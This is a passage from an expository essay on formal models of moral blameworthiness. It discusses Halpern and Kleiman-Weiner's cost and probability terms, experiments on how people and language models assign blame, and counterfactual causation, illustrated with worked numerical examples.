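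### Costs that should not excuse

The costs depend on the agent's own utilities, so an agent who hates helping is blamed less for not helping. Suppose two neighbours could each have saved a stranger with an hour's work. The hour has a cost of 10 for the friendly neighbour and 80 for the other, who resents helping strangers. With δ = 1 and N = 100, the friendly neighbour's degree of blameworthiness is 0.9 and the resentful neighbour's is 0.2.

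Hartford gives an apparent counterexample. The recital is on a warm evening and the journey is easy, but the person who promised to attend finds it tiresome to make an effort for friends, and going would require an exhausting show of false enthusiasm. This difficulty comes from not caring enough, and Hartford denies that it reduces the blame for breaking the promise.

Practical Ethics' *how morality might ask less of scrooges and more of kinder folks* (2015) explores an intuition that may support the neighbours' scores, that a kind person who fails to help is more open to criticism than a Scrooge who does the same. It considers whether the kind person's failure might be wrong, blameworthy or merely irrational. The scores rank the neighbours in the right order if the kind person's failure is more blameworthy, but they are still wrong if it is only more irrational because it conflicts with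 what that person cares about.

A judge could replace the agent's utilities with those of a reasonable person, which would give the two neighbours the same score. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner warn that people will be far from agreeing on what those utilities are. The replacement could also remove excuses that most people would accept, such as a severe fear of water, which makes wading into a lake worse for someone who has it than for a reasonable person who doesn't. The formula allows a judge to keep this excuse and reject the resentful neighbour's by counting fear as a cost variable and leaving out resentment, but it provides no reason for treating the two differently.

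Gains from wrongdoing raise a similar problem. Suppose a poisoner kills a relative for an inheritance worth 50, which the poisoner would otherwise have lost. If receiving the inheritance is a cost variable and N = 100, the poisoner's score for the death is only 0.5. The two formal conditions allow the inheritance to count as a cost variable, because losing it lowers the poisoner's utility. Only the informal description of cost variables as features like difficulty and danger rules it out.

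The trolley problem shows why one might want a broader notion of cost. If an agent pulls the lever, δ for the death of the man on the side track is 1, and leaving the lever alone would have taken no effort. The blameworthiness score is therefore also 1, and Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner use the separate notion of intention to explain why pulling the lever may still be permissible.

Suppose the deaths of the five count as a cost of not pulling the lever, with a utility of −1 for each death. The actual world has a utility of −1. If the five also died, as they would have had the lever not been pulled, and the man on the side track still died, the utility would be −6. Not pulling then has an extra cost of 5, and the score for the one death falls to 0.5 with N = 10 and to about 0.17 with N = 6. This makes the measure more like ordinary blame, but "cost" now covers any reason against the alternative,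 and we need a moral theory to explain why five deaths count as a cost and a lost inheritance does not.

### Absolute and relative sacrifice

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner measure how much more the alternative would have cost than the agent's actual action. Cao and Naumov (2019), in *The Limits of Morality in Strategic Games*, call this difference the relative sacrifice. They base their own measure on the absolute sacrifice, which is the full cost of the preventive action, regardless of the cost of what the agent did.

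The main example is the death of a two-year-old girl, known as Little Yueyue, in the Chinese city of Foshan in 2011. A van ran her over, and 18 people passed by before someone helped. Some commentators defended the passers-by, arguing that helpers risked having to pay. In an earlier case in Nanjing, a young man took an injured woman to hospital, and a court ordered him to pay 40% of her medical costs.

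In Cao and Naumov's simplified version, there are three passers-by, and helping costs ¥1,000. Either of the first two could save the girl, but the third arrives too late. An agent or group is blameable for an outcome with degree s if the outcome occurred and they could have prevented it at a cost of at most s. The first two passers-by are therefore each blameable with degree 1,000, and the third is not blameable at all. A higher degree means a greater sacrifice and thus a better excuse. The action must guarantee prevention, so a rope that gives a swimmer a 0.4 chance of survival would not count.

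Cao and Naumov then suppose that the first passer-by was a parent on the way to buy a ¥1,000 wheelchair for an ill child. Helping the girl would have cost no more than the wheelchair, so the relative sacrifice is zero. They think the absolute sacrifice of ¥1,000 is probably the better measure here. If money is the only cost, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula gives the parent a blameworthiness score of 1. For someone who walked past and kept the money, helping would have cost ¥1,000 more, so with N = 2,000 the score would be only 0.5. It seems perverse to blame the parent more than that person.

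This result depends on leaving the wheelchair out of the costs. If helping the girl means that the child goes without a wheelchair, that is a cost of helping. Suppose the wheelchair is worth ¥1,000 to the parent. If the cost variables include the child's lack of it, the extra cost of helping is ¥1,000 and the parent's score is also 0.5. But counting forgone benefits is what gave the poisoner an excuse. The relative measure handles the wheelchair case only if the judge decides which forgone benefits count.

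For other cases, Cao and Naumov recommend the relative measure, such as when a firm saves money on safety and a small additional expense might have prevented an accident. If a safe machine costs 1,010,000 and an unsafe one 1,000,000, the relevant sacrifice is the extra 10,000, not the whole price of the safe machine.

The two measures often agree once one subtracts the cost that every action shares. Cao and Naumov do this by assuming that some action costs nothing. Naumov and Yew subtract the cost of the lowest-cost action from all the others. If four actions are guaranteed to kill 5, 9, 5 and 7 people, their costs become 0, 4, 0 and 2. The absolute and relative sacrifices are then the same whenever the agent chose the lowest-cost action. If the firm had to buy one of the two machines, both measures give 10,000. They differ for agents like the parent, who was already spending money on something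 else.

### Do people reduce blame for costly alternatives?

Some psychological findings support the general idea. *Anticipated Guilt for Not Helping and Anticipated Warm Glow for Helping* reports that people see a strong responsibility to help when it takes little effort and a weak one when it takes a lot. The formula makes more specific predictions, which one can compare with judgements about teamwork.

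*Language models assign responsibility based on actual rather than counterfactual contributions* (Xiang, Bigelow and colleagues, 2025) describes a fictional game show in which two contestants try to lift a box together. Each contestant's strength, from 1 to 10, is the greatest force they can exert, and their effort is the percentage of that strength they use. The team succeeds if the forces they exert add up to at least the weight of the box. In each of 55 scenarios, the contestants have the same strength, make the same effort or exert the same force, and participants rate how much blame each contestant deserves for a failure, or how much credit for a success.

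The model that best fits people's ratings averages two parts. The first is how little effort the contestant made. The second is counterfactual and depends on how many of the contestant's higher effort levels would have led to success, and how many of the partner's would have. Blame rises if the contestant could easily have changed the result and falls if the partner could have.

Suppose both contestants have a strength of 5 and the box weighs 5. The first uses 20% effort and the second 60%, so their combined force is 4 and they fail. With the partner's effort fixed, about 76% of the higher effort levels available to the first contestant would have lifted the box, compared with about 53% for the second. The first contestant also tried less hard, so both parts of the model assign that contestant more blame. Across the scenarios, the model's predictions correlated with people's ratings at 0.92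 for failures and 0.90 for successes.

To compare Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula with these results, suppose that each contestant knows how hard the partner will try, that each additional percentage point of effort costs 1, and that N = 125. In each example below, the team falls short by one unit of force. Either contestant could have made up the difference, so δ is 1 for both. The last column shows how people generally judged each type of scenario.

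| Contestants | Extra effort needed | Score under the formula | People's judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same strength (5), efforts 20% and 60% | 20 and 20 points | 0.84 and 0.84 | More blame for the one who tried less |
| Same effort (50%), strengths 8 and 4 | 12.5 and 25 points | 0.90 and 0.80 | Similar blame |
| Same force (2), strengths 10 and 4 | 10 and 25 points | 0.92 and 0.80 | More blame for the stronger one, who tried less |

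When the contestants exert the same force, the formula correctly predicts that people blame the stronger one more, since that contestant could have closed the gap with less extra effort. It fits less well when they have the same strength, because it leaves out how hard each of them was already trying. One can fix this by assuming that effort becomes more painful as it increases, so that going from 60% to 80% is harder than going from 20% to 40%. That assumption does not help when the contestants make the same effort. The stronger one could still have closed the gap with less extra effort, yet people blame the two about equally. A larger N would shrink the predicted difference, but it would also weaken the correct prediction for contestants who exert the same force.

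People seem to blame others for holding back effort as well as for passing up an easy remedy. This is closer to Hartford's emphasis on concern than to a calculation of the alternative's extra burden. The evidence is indirect, though, because the scenarios vary how much effort the contestants made, not how unpleasant the effort was. A stricter test would vary only the burden of the alternative and keep the outcome, the probabilities and the agent's conduct the same.

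What a contestant could have achieved apparently matters less for reward than for blame and credit. In *People reward others based on their willingness to exert effort*, Xiang, Landy and colleagues asked 360 participants to award bonuses in the same kind of scenarios. The contestants' actual effort explains the bonuses better than the combined model does. The language models in the box-lifting study, GPT-4 and two other OpenAI models, based their judgments mainly on force. In *Actual or counterfactual?*, Xiang, Bigelow and colleagues (2025) found the same tendency across ten models, which differed from people when the team failed.

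### When cost needs counterfactuals

Avoidability passes the intervention test, but the cost term sometimes fails it because it is a nested counterfactual. It combines the values the cost variables would have under the alternative with everything else as it is under the agent's actual choice.

In many cases this causes no trouble. Suppose the utility is the sum of a term g for the cost variables and a term for everything else, and the cost variables do not influence anything else. The second term then has the same value in w(a) and w(a'), so it cancels. The extra cost of a' is the expected value of g under a minus its expected value under a'. An experimenter could measure these two expected values separately, by having the agent do a in some cases and a' in others. Bob's case meets these conditions. Interventions are also enough if, as in the trolley model, the alternative would give the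 variables in question the same values in every setting.

Otherwise the hidden connection between the two actions can matter. Suppose an agent stays at home but could have gone out to help a neighbour. The agent has two copies of an important document, one at home and one in a bag. Losing one copy does no harm, but losing both has a utility of −10. Let R be 1 if the home copy is destroyed and K be 1 if the copy in the bag is destroyed. K is the only cost variable, and U is again the toss of an unseen fair coin.

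If the agent stays, R = U and K = 0, so only the home copy is at risk. If the agent helps, R = 0 and only the copy in the bag is at risk, with K = U in model 1 and K = 1 − U in model 2.

| Coin | Home copy destroyed if the agent stays | Bag copy destroyed if the agent helps, model 1 | Bag copy destroyed if the agent helps, model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| U = 0 | no | no | yes |
| U = 1 | yes | yes | no |

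Every intervention, including setting K or R directly, has the same results in both models. Staying destroys the home copy half the time, and helping destroys the bag copy half the time.

The cost of helping still differs between the two models. The formula keeps the agent at home and gives K the value it would have had if the agent had helped. In model 1, this destroys both copies whenever the coin shows 1, so the expected cost is 0.5 × 10 = 5. In model 2, exactly one copy is destroyed on every toss, and the cost is 0. If the neighbour suffers a harm that helping would certainly have prevented, and N = 10, the agent's degree of blameworthiness is 0.5 in model 1 and 1 in model 2. Both the cost term and the full formula therefore fail the intervention test.

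The unknown quantity is the probability that staying would destroy the home copy *and* helping would destroy the bag copy. As with PNS in the coin models, experiments can establish only that it lies between 0 and 0.5. Describing the loss with a separate variable S, which is 1 when both copies are gone, and setting the utility to −10 × S doesn't change this. The utility then has a single simple term, but K influences S, so the cost variables affect the rest of the world.

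The example also casts doubt on the cost formula. In model 1, the agent gets an excuse based on the loss of both copies, which neither staying nor helping could cause.

Hammond and Belle avoid this problem by defining the cost of an action as the negative of its expected utility, counting all its outcomes. Every variable then has the value it would have under the same action, so interventional probabilities are enough. In the document example, staying and helping both have an expected utility of 0 in both models, so helping has no extra cost.

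Hammond and Belle say that their version gives the same blame scores as Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's original. This is true if the cost variables include everything that affects the utility, but the original's conditions often rule that out. In Bob's case, Tom's survival would have to be a cost variable, but the conditions exclude it because it is a benefit of the sacrifice and leaving it out increases the cost. The cost of Bob's sacrifice is 100 in the original and 100 − 20 = 80 in Hammond and Belle's version, which subtracts the value Bob places on Tom's survival. With N = 200, his score rises from 0.5 to 0.6. If Bob hated Tom and assigned +20 to his death, the cost would be 120 and the score only 0.4, so an expected-utility measure reduces blame further for agents who wish their victims ill.

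Assigning a utility directly to the cost variables and taking its expected value under each action keeps the burden separate from the benefit and still requires only interventions. Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, allow for this by dropping the utility function from the epistemic state and taking the expected cost of each action as given. They treat the costs of coordinating a group the same way. The cost of Bob's sacrifice would again be 100, whether he loved Tom or hated him.

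## Whose probabilities count, and from what moment

To calculate avoidability and cost, a judge needs a probability distribution over causal settings. Friedenberg and Halpern note that the definition takes anyone's epistemic state as input, so it does not specify whose distribution to use. A judge could use what the agent believed, what the agent ought to have believed, or what came to light afterwards, and the same act could get a different score in each case.

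Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner give two examples in which the agent's own beliefs seem to be the wrong choice. In one, a driver who has had several bottles of beer thinks an accident is unlikely, then runs over a pedestrian. In the other, a doctor prescribes a medicine, honestly believing that it has no harmful side effects, and a patient with a heart condition dies. The literature sent to the doctor contained a specific warning about such patients, but the doctor was too lazy to read it. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner would use the probabilities that the doctor would have had after reading it.

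Suppose that, according to the warning, 30% of such patients die if they take the medicine and 5% die if they do not. The doctor believes the medicine makes no difference, so δ for the patient's death is 0 under the doctor's probabilities. Under the probabilities in the warning, δ is 0.30 − 0.05 = 0.25.

### The agent's own beliefs or better ones

The main reason for using the agent's own probabilities is that people can act only on what they believe. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept this up to a point. They generally would not blame an agent for an outcome if the agent did not think an action could affect it, provided that the agent's beliefs were reasonable.

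*Ignorance as an excuse, formally* (Kubyshkina, Pereira and Petrolo, 2025) discusses an example by the philosopher Rik Peels. A father gives his daughter a piece of chocolate, with no reason to suspect that a maniac has poisoned it. Someone who knew all the facts would put the probability of harm at 1, but the father seems blameless. The example counts against using a fully informed observer's probabilities, but not against using reasonable beliefs, because a reasonable person in the father's position would also have thought the chocolate was safe.

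The argument for using reasonable beliefs to judge blame is that carelessness would otherwise be an excuse. The less a doctor read, the lower their blameworthiness score would be. Chockler and Halpern observe in *Responsibility and Blame* that what a doctor should have known may matter more in legal arguments than what the doctor did know.

Someone who favors using the agent's own beliefs could reply that the doctor is to blame for an earlier choice not to read the literature. But the doctor's beliefs at that time may also have been careless. Suppose the doctor thought the literature had a 1% chance of containing this warning. By the doctor's own estimate, reading it would have lowered the probability of the patient's death by only 0.01 × 0.25 = 0.0025. People who badly underestimate the value of checking would still get very low blameworthiness scores.

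Reasonable beliefs can also produce scores that are too low. A nurse may know that a patient has a rare allergy that a reasonable person could not have discovered. If the nurse gives the patient the dangerous drug anyway, the nurse's knowledge should count. One solution is to ask what a reasonable person would believe given all the evidence the agent had and any evidence the agent should have gathered.

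This still leaves agents who wrongly expect to do harm. Suppose a host serves a guest a cake, believing it is poisonous, although any reasonable person could tell that it is not. The guest's death has a δ of 0 under reasonable beliefs but may have a δ of 1 under the host's own. The higher score better reflects how most people would judge the host. A judge could calculate both scores and use the higher one, but Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner do not propose such a rule.

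Leaving the choice open has some advantages. In *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, Halpern (2014) defends a similar openness in his definition of causation, which gives different answers for different models of the same events. He thinks people should argue about which model describes the world better, as they already do in court. The definition of blameworthiness likewise lets a prosecutor and a defence lawyer agree on the formula and argue about what the doctor should have known.

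Correcting an agent's probabilities does not always raise the score by much. Suppose a drunk driver has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing a pedestrian on a particular journey, and a sober driver has a 1 in 10,000 chance. A drunk driver who thinks drinking makes no difference has δ = 0 for the death, relative to driving sober. With the correct probabilities, δ is only 0.0009. An act that adds a small risk of a terrible outcome gets a low score for that outcome, however reckless the act was.

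### When ignorance excuses

Peels distinguishes several kinds of ignorance. He argues that falsely believing something is untrue, or never having thought about it, can excuse someone fully, while having considered it and suspended judgement can excuse them only in part. In a second version of his example, the father has heard on the news that someone is poisoning chocolate in the neighbourhood. He notices that the bar is open, but remembers that his family often leaves opened bars lying around, and gives it to his daughter. Peels thinks this father is blameworthy, though less so than if he had known the bar was poisoned.

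Kubyshkina and colleagues turn the idea of a full excuse into a logic. Their operator I applies to a statement when the statement is true in the actual world but not in any other world the agent considers possible. They use three truth values, so a statement can also be neither true nor false in such a world, which represents something the agent has never thought about. In the first chocolate example, the father does not consider any world in which the chocolate might be poisoned, so he is excusably ignorant. The news adds such a world, so he loses the excuse.

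In terms of probability, this resembles excusing people only for possibilities to which they give no weight. The blameworthiness formula is more gradual. If the father thinks there is a 5% chance that the chocolate contains a deadly poison, δ for his daughter's death is 0.05, compared with 1 if he had known it did. This fits Peels's view that suspended judgement is a partial excuse, although 0.05 seems very low for a father who took that risk with his child.

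The formula is less suited to things the agent never thought about. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner assume, for simplicity, that all the causal models an agent considers possible have the same variables. To describe a father who never thought of poison, a judge has to include a variable for poisoning and give poisoning a probability of zero. The model then treats him as if he were certain there was no poison.

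Neither the formula nor the logic determines whether the agent's ignorance was their own fault. The lazy doctor was sure that the medicine was safe, so the operator I applies to the danger, but someone has to judge separately whether the doctor should have known better.

Peels also lists four things that a person may be ignorant of: their obligation, their ability to meet it, how to meet it, and what will happen if they do not. Ignorance of the last three can lower δ when we calculate it from the agent's own beliefs. For example, suppose a bystander knows that one of ten switches will stop a dangerous machine but not which one, and has time to press only one. Each switch has a 0.1 chance of preventing the accident, so δ for doing nothing is 0.1. Ignorance of an obligation does not change any of these probabilities, so someone who sincerely believes that they owe nothing to strangers has the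 same δ as someone who knows better. The formula does not determine whether such moral ignorance is an excuse, so the judge must decide.

### Using several distributions

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner acknowledge that people do not have complete probability distributions in their heads and will not agree on what a reasonable person's distribution would be. They suggest that further work could replace the single distribution with a set of distributions.

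Suppose one expert puts the probability of harm at 0.9 under the action taken and 0.7 under the alternative, while another puts them at 0.5 and 0.3. The experts disagree about how dangerous the situation was, but both sets of figures give a δ of 0.2. Combining the highest and lowest figures from different experts would be a mistake, because δ could then be anything from 0 to 0.6. If a third expert says 0.60 and 0.55, δ ranges from 0.05 to 0.2, and a judge who gives the agent the benefit of the doubt would use 0.05.

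With more than one alternative, the order of the calculation can change the score. Suppose a swimmer will certainly drown if a bystander does nothing. One expert thinks that a rope would have saved the swimmer with probability 0.8 and that a boat would have been useless, while another thinks the reverse. If costs are equal, both experts give the bystander a score of 0.8 for doing nothing. But if one first takes the lowest δ for each alternative, the rope and the boat both get 0, so the bystander's score is 0. Scoring the bystander separately under each expert's probabilities seems better if the bystander should have known whether the rope or the boat would work, and taking the lowest δ first seems better if nobody could have known. So even with a set of distributions, one still has to decide what the agent ought to have believed.

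### Luck in the result

The probabilities describe the situation before the agent acts, no matter whose they are, so what happens afterwards does not affect the degree of blameworthiness. *Crime and punishment* (Cushman, 2008) begins with two men, Hal and Peter, who drink beer at a bar and lose control of their cars on icy roads while driving home. Hal hits a tree and Peter kills a young girl. In Massachusetts, Hal could expect a $250 fine, while Peter would face two and a half to fifteen years in prison. If they had the same beliefs and took the same risks, they have the same degree of blameworthiness for the death of a child, even though no child died in Hal's case.

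Cushman tested how far people's judgements depend on luck of this kind. He wrote stories in eight everyday contexts and varied three things independently: whether the agent believed the act would cause harm, whether the agent wanted it to, and whether it did. In one story, Jenny welds a piece of metal that her partner is holding. The versions differ in whether she thinks the heat will burn her partner's hand, whether she wants it to, and whether her partner is burned or lets go in time.

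This produced 64 stories. Each participant read eight online, one from each context, and rated them from 1 to 7. Separate groups of 160 people rated how wrong the behaviour was, how permissible it was, how much blame the agent deserved and how much punishment. Cushman averaged the ratings for each story and calculated how much of the variation within each context came from each factor, with the rest coming from interactions and error.

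| Judgement | Agent's belief | Agent's desire | Whether harm occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongness | 62% | 21% | 3% |
| Permissibility | 63% | 21% | 3% |
| Blame | 50% | 13% | 22% |
| Punishment | 38% | 30% | 20% |

The result of the act hardly affected ratings of wrongness and permissibility, but it substantially affected blame and punishment. Cushman suggests that people use two processes. In one, they start from the agent's action and examine the state of mind behind it, and in the other, they start from a harm and look for whoever caused it.

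Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner cite these findings as a reason to have separate formal notions for judgements made before and after the event. The findings suggest that what they call "blameworthiness" is closer to what Cushman's participants called wrongness than to what the participants called blame. The match is imperfect because the agent's desires affected ratings of wrongness but are not part of δ. The agents in the stories either believed or did not believe that harm would follow, so the stories do not test whether people's judgements rise in proportion to the probability of harm.

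A further experiment makes it harder to explain ratings of blame by the agent's state of mind alone. In the new stories, harm always occurs, but sometimes the agent does not cause it. For example, Jenny's partner lets go of the metal in time, then picks up another hot piece and is burned. Whether the agent caused the harm explained 56% of the variation in blame and 36% in punishment, but only 6% in wrongness. When agents tried and failed to cause harm, people blamed them less if the victim suffered the harm in some other way than if no harm occurred. The agent's beliefs and chances of success could be the same in both cases, so no measure based only on the situation before the act can reproduce this difference.

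Outcomes may affect blame partly by changing people's judgements about what the agent should have foreseen. Kupfer, Fessler and colleagues (2026), in *Mental states*, review a study in which Kneer and Machery found two reasons why people judge severe harms more harshly. People inferred that the agent had been more negligent, and they wanted harsher penalties even when the researchers controlled for perceived negligence. The inference about negligence is compatible with Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's approach, since people may treat a serious accident as evidence that the risk was higher than it seemed. The desire for harsher penalties is not compatible with it, because that desire remains when perceived negligence is held constant.

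People's estimates of what an agent believed may also be biased. Kupfer and colleagues describe an experiment about a speeding driver who causes an accident. Participants thought the driver was more reckless or selfish if the trip was to hide cocaine than if it was to hide an anniversary present. A judge who tries to reconstruct the agent's probabilities after the event could make the same mistake.

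### Judging after the harm has occurred

A judge who thinks that results should count could update the probabilities on what happened. Suppose the agent did a and the harm φ followed. Once the judge knows this, the probability that φ follows a is 1, since intervening to make the agent do what the agent did anyway changes nothing. Avoidability relative to a' then becomes

1 − Pr([A←a']φ | A = a, φ) = Pr([A←a'](not φ) | A = a, φ).

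The vertical bar means "given that". The right side is the probability of necessity (PN), the chance that this harm would not have occurred under the alternative. So the formula for δ becomes PN if it uses the judge's updated beliefs instead of beliefs from before the act.

The update changes what a judge needs to know. Suppose the probability of harm is 0.9 under a and 0.3 under a', and the agent's choice is independent of the outside factors. Before the event, δ is 0.6. The table shows two models that fit these figures, with the number of cases out of 100 in which the harm would follow each action.

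| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Harm only under a | 60 | 70 |
| Harm under either action | 30 | 20 |
| Harm only under a' | 0 | 10 |
| No harm under either action | 10 | 0 |
| **Total with harm under a** | 90 | 90 |
| **Total with harm under a'** | 30 | 30 |

In both models, harm would follow a in 90 of the 100 cases. In model X, the alternative would have avoided the harm in 60 of these, so PN is 60/90, or about 0.67. In model Y, it would have avoided the harm in 70, so PN is 70/90, or about 0.78. These are the lowest and highest values that Tian and Pearl's bounds allow for these figures. If the agent is equally likely to choose a in both models, every intervention has the same results in both. PN therefore fails the intervention test, but δ passes because it is calculated from 0.9 and 0.3 in both models.

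PN also depends on whether the choice is independent of the outside factors. If everyone who chooses a would suffer the harm under either action, PN is 0, because the alternative would not have helped any of them. If everyone who chooses a would suffer the harm only under a, PN is 1. Tian and Pearl show that without information about how people choose, the experimental probabilities place no limits on PN. But if the act never prevents the harm, experiments and records of free choices together determine PN exactly, even when hidden factors influence the choice.

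PN can be high when δ is very low. For the drunk driver with a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing a pedestrian, δ was 0.0009. If a pedestrian dies and the choice to drink is independent of the other factors, PN is at least 0.0009 / 0.001 = 0.9, so there is at least a 90% chance that this pedestrian would have lived if the driver had been sober. PN is much closer to how people talk about Peter, and it does not apply to Hal, who killed nobody.

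But PN would be a poor measure of blame by itself. Suppose a careful, sober driver goes out to buy groceries, with a one in a million chance of killing someone, and a child runs in front of the car and dies. If the child would certainly have lived had the driver stayed at home, PN is 1, which is at least as high as the drunk driver's score. This is because PN measures how much the harm depended on the choice, not whether the driver could have foreseen it.

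What a judge learns after the event can also change the score. Chockler and Halpern describe a firing squad of ten excellent marksmen, only one of whom has live bullets, and none of them knows which one. Before they shoot, each marksman has a 0.1 chance of being the one who will kill the prisoner, so δ for shooting rather than refusing is 0.1, the same as each marksman's degree of blame under Chockler and Halpern's own measure. The prisoner's death does not reveal who had the live bullets, so PN is also 0.1. If someone then inspects the rifles, the updated score is 1 for one marksman and 0 for the other nine, though all ten made the same choice with the same beliefs. A judge who knew everything about a case would always give a score of 1 or 0, depending on whether the harm would have occurred under the alternative.

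Estimating PN for harms that come in degrees requires stronger assumptions. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying and bounding the probability of necessity for causes of effects*, extend PN to outcomes with several ordered levels. Monotonicity alone does not generally determine PN for these outcomes. It is enough when combined with the assumption that the act never moves the outcome by more than one level, but data cannot confirm that assumption. In their example of a job training programme with three levels of income, the share of high-income trainees who would have earned less without the training lies between 17% and 88%. If the training never lowered anyone's income, the share is 17%. A court that asked whether an injury would have been less serious under another action could face an equally wide range.

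### Learning the numbers from data

In most of the examples so far, someone stipulates the probabilities and utilities. Hammond and Belle instead designed their system to learn them from records of decisions. To their knowledge, it was the first proposal of its kind. Each record lists the circumstances, the decisions and, where available, the outcomes. The system learns how likely each combination of these is, and the user can add rules that exclude impossible combinations, such as a positive result from a test that nobody carried out.

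Such records show only what happened after the decisions people made, while δ requires the probability of harm if the agent were made to do something else. Hammond and Belle bridge this gap by assuming that the recorded circumstances include all the direct causes of the action. In that case, people in the same circumstances who acted differently are comparable. One can find the rate of harm under an action in each set of circumstances, then average these rates according to how common the circumstances are:

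Pr([A←a]φ) = Σ Pr(φ | a, x) × Pr(x), summed over all circumstances x.

Suppose half of a hospital's patients are strong and half are frail. Surgery kills 10% of the strong patients and 50% of the frail ones, and surgeons operate on 80% of the strong patients but only 20% of the frail ones. Among the patients who have surgery, 18% die. If surgeons operated on everyone, the probability of death would be 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 50% = 30%. If the records did not include frailty, the system would use 18% and underestimate the risk of surgery.

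This method provides the interventional probabilities that δ requires, but it does not provide PN. Hammond and Belle's distribution covers combinations of circumstances, decisions and outcomes, and it adds together the probabilities of all the causal models that lead to the same combination. If the records do not include the coin, the distribution would be the same for both coin models.

The system can also learn utilities, if we assume, as Hammond and Belle do, that the probability of a decision is proportional to its expected utility, so people make a decision with twice the expected utility twice as often. They defend the general idea that people more often choose what they expect to be better. But the assumption is risky for a theory of blame, because a common harmful practice would appear valuable. The resulting epistemic state also describes how a group of people usually behaves, which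 may differ both from what the agent believed and from what the agent should have believed.

Hammond and Belle tested the system in three settings. The first used 100,000 artificial records of lung cancer diagnosis, generated from a published model of the medical decisions. Before choosing a treatment, doctors can use a CT scan or a mediastinoscopy, a surgical examination of the area between the lungs, to check whether the cancer has spread there. If it has not, a CT scan is more likely than a mediastinoscopy to give a false positive and lead to the wrong treatment. Using only a CT scan scored 0.013, compared with 0.000 for using only a mediastinoscopy. Not performing a mediastinoscopy scored 0 when the outcome was death during diagnosis, since the procedure makes such a death more likely.

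The second test used 7,446 records from a game in which more than 1,000 people assigned tasks to virtual workers. Players who did not spread tasks evenly had a blameworthiness score of 0.002 for failing to get the top rating for timeliness. Players also reported how happy they were with the results, which let Hammond and Belle check their assumption about utility. The data do not support the assumption, because players showed no obvious tendency to choose the strategies that made them happier. Hammond and Belle suggest that players may not have had time to learn which strategies worked, or that the strategies made little difference.

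For the third test, Hammond and Belle ran a small survey about trolley problems. Those in danger could be one stranger, five, a hundred, or the participant's pet, best friend or family. Participants could do nothing, flip a switch that worked with probability 0.6, push whoever was on the side track in front of the trolley, which worked with probability 0.8, or sacrifice themselves and save everyone else. The survey collected 360 answers for 30 scenarios, an average of 12 each. The system's most likely decision matched the majority's choice in all 30.

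With five people on the main track and one on the side track, someone who flips the switch scores 0 for the five deaths relative to doing nothing. The overall score is 0.307, because the agent could have jumped in front of the trolley instead. The switch fails with probability 0.4, so δ relative to jumping should be about 0.4. Taking the agent's own death into account reduces this by only about a quarter. Many people would find it strange to assign this much blame to someone who tried to save five strangers but did not die for them.

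Hammond and Belle also used the survey to show how the agent's uncertainty affects the scores. Suppose a hundred people are on the main track, and the agent cannot tell whether the people on the side track are strangers or the agent's family. The user can change these probabilities without retraining the system. When the probability that they are the agent's family rises from 0.3 to 0.6, the score for killing the family by flipping the switch rises from 0.264 to 0.554. The score for letting the hundred die by doing nothing falls from 0.153 to 0.110, because saving them has a higher expected cost.

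These results are not evidence that people assign blame in the same way. The trolley survey asked participants what they would do, not how much they would blame someone who did it, and the other two datasets contain no judgements of blame either. Hammond and Belle checked only whether scores were zero where they expected no blame and higher where they expected more. They say a proper measure of accuracy might require an extensive survey of people's opinions. Any program that calculated the formula correctly would pass many of their checks. For example, if an action makes a harm less likely than the alternative does, its δ relative to that alternative is always 0, whatever people think of the action.

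Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, compared 32 language models with human experts on 7,639 questions about responsibility and blame. Two of the factors they study are close to the components of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition. "Controllability" is whether the agent could have prevented the outcome, and "foreknowledge" is whether the agent knew or should have foreseen it. The models only partly agreed with the experts, and larger models tended to agree more. Yu and colleagues also detected some of the factors in the models' internal activity, and changing that activity shifted the models' judgements in the direction that psychological theories predict. But they record foreknowledge only as present or absent, and they treat an agent who should have known of a danger the same as one who did know. Their results therefore do not show whether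 people or language models would judge the lazy doctor by the doctor's own beliefs or by the warning that the doctor did not read.

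## Whether the act caused the outcome, and outcomes that would have come anyway

Cushman's experiments suggest that people blame agents more for harms they caused, but Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's degree of blameworthiness depends only on the situation before the act. They call causation, by contrast, "purely retrospective" because it concerns what actually happened.

An agent can cause a harm without being blameworthy for it. In an example from Beckers, a hotel guest turns on the light in a room and causes a short circuit that the guest could not have foreseen. An agent can also be blameworthy for a harm that someone else caused. Suppose two snipers fire at a man, and the faster one's bullet kills him before the slower one's arrives. The slower shot did not cause the death, but if the slower sniper thought the other had a 20% chance of missing, and was sure of hitting the man in that case,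 the slower sniper's δ for the death is 0.2.

### But-for causes and backup causes

An event is a *but-for cause* of an outcome if both occurred and the outcome would not have occurred without the event. In the notation of causal models, X = x is a but-for cause of φ in a causal setting if X = x and φ are true there, and [X←x'](not φ) is true there for some other value x'.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner illustrate the problem with this definition using an example about two children. Suzy throws a rock at a bottle and shatters it. Billy is waiting with another rock and would have thrown it if Suzy had not. Let ST be 1 if Suzy throws, BT be 1 if Billy throws, and BS be 1 if the bottle shatters. The equations are BT = 1 − ST and BS = ST or BT. Billy never threw, so he did not cause the bottle to shatter. Suzy obviously did, but her throw is not a but-for cause, because Billy would have shattered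 the bottle if she had not thrown.

The definition that Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner use has three conditions. X = x, which may combine several events, is an *actual cause* of φ in a causal setting if:

- **AC1.** X = x and φ are both true in the setting.
- **AC2.** There is a set W of variables, with actual values w, and an alternative value x', such that [X←x', W←w](not φ) is true.
- **AC3.** No smaller part of X = x meets the first two conditions.

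AC2 allows one to hold some of the actual facts fixed while changing the candidate cause. If W is empty, it is the but-for test. For Suzy, one holds fixed the fact that Billy did not throw:

| | Suzy throws (ST) | Billy throws (BT) | Bottle shatters (BS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Suzy doesn't throw | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Suzy doesn't throw, and Billy's not throwing is held fixed | 0 | 0 | 0 |

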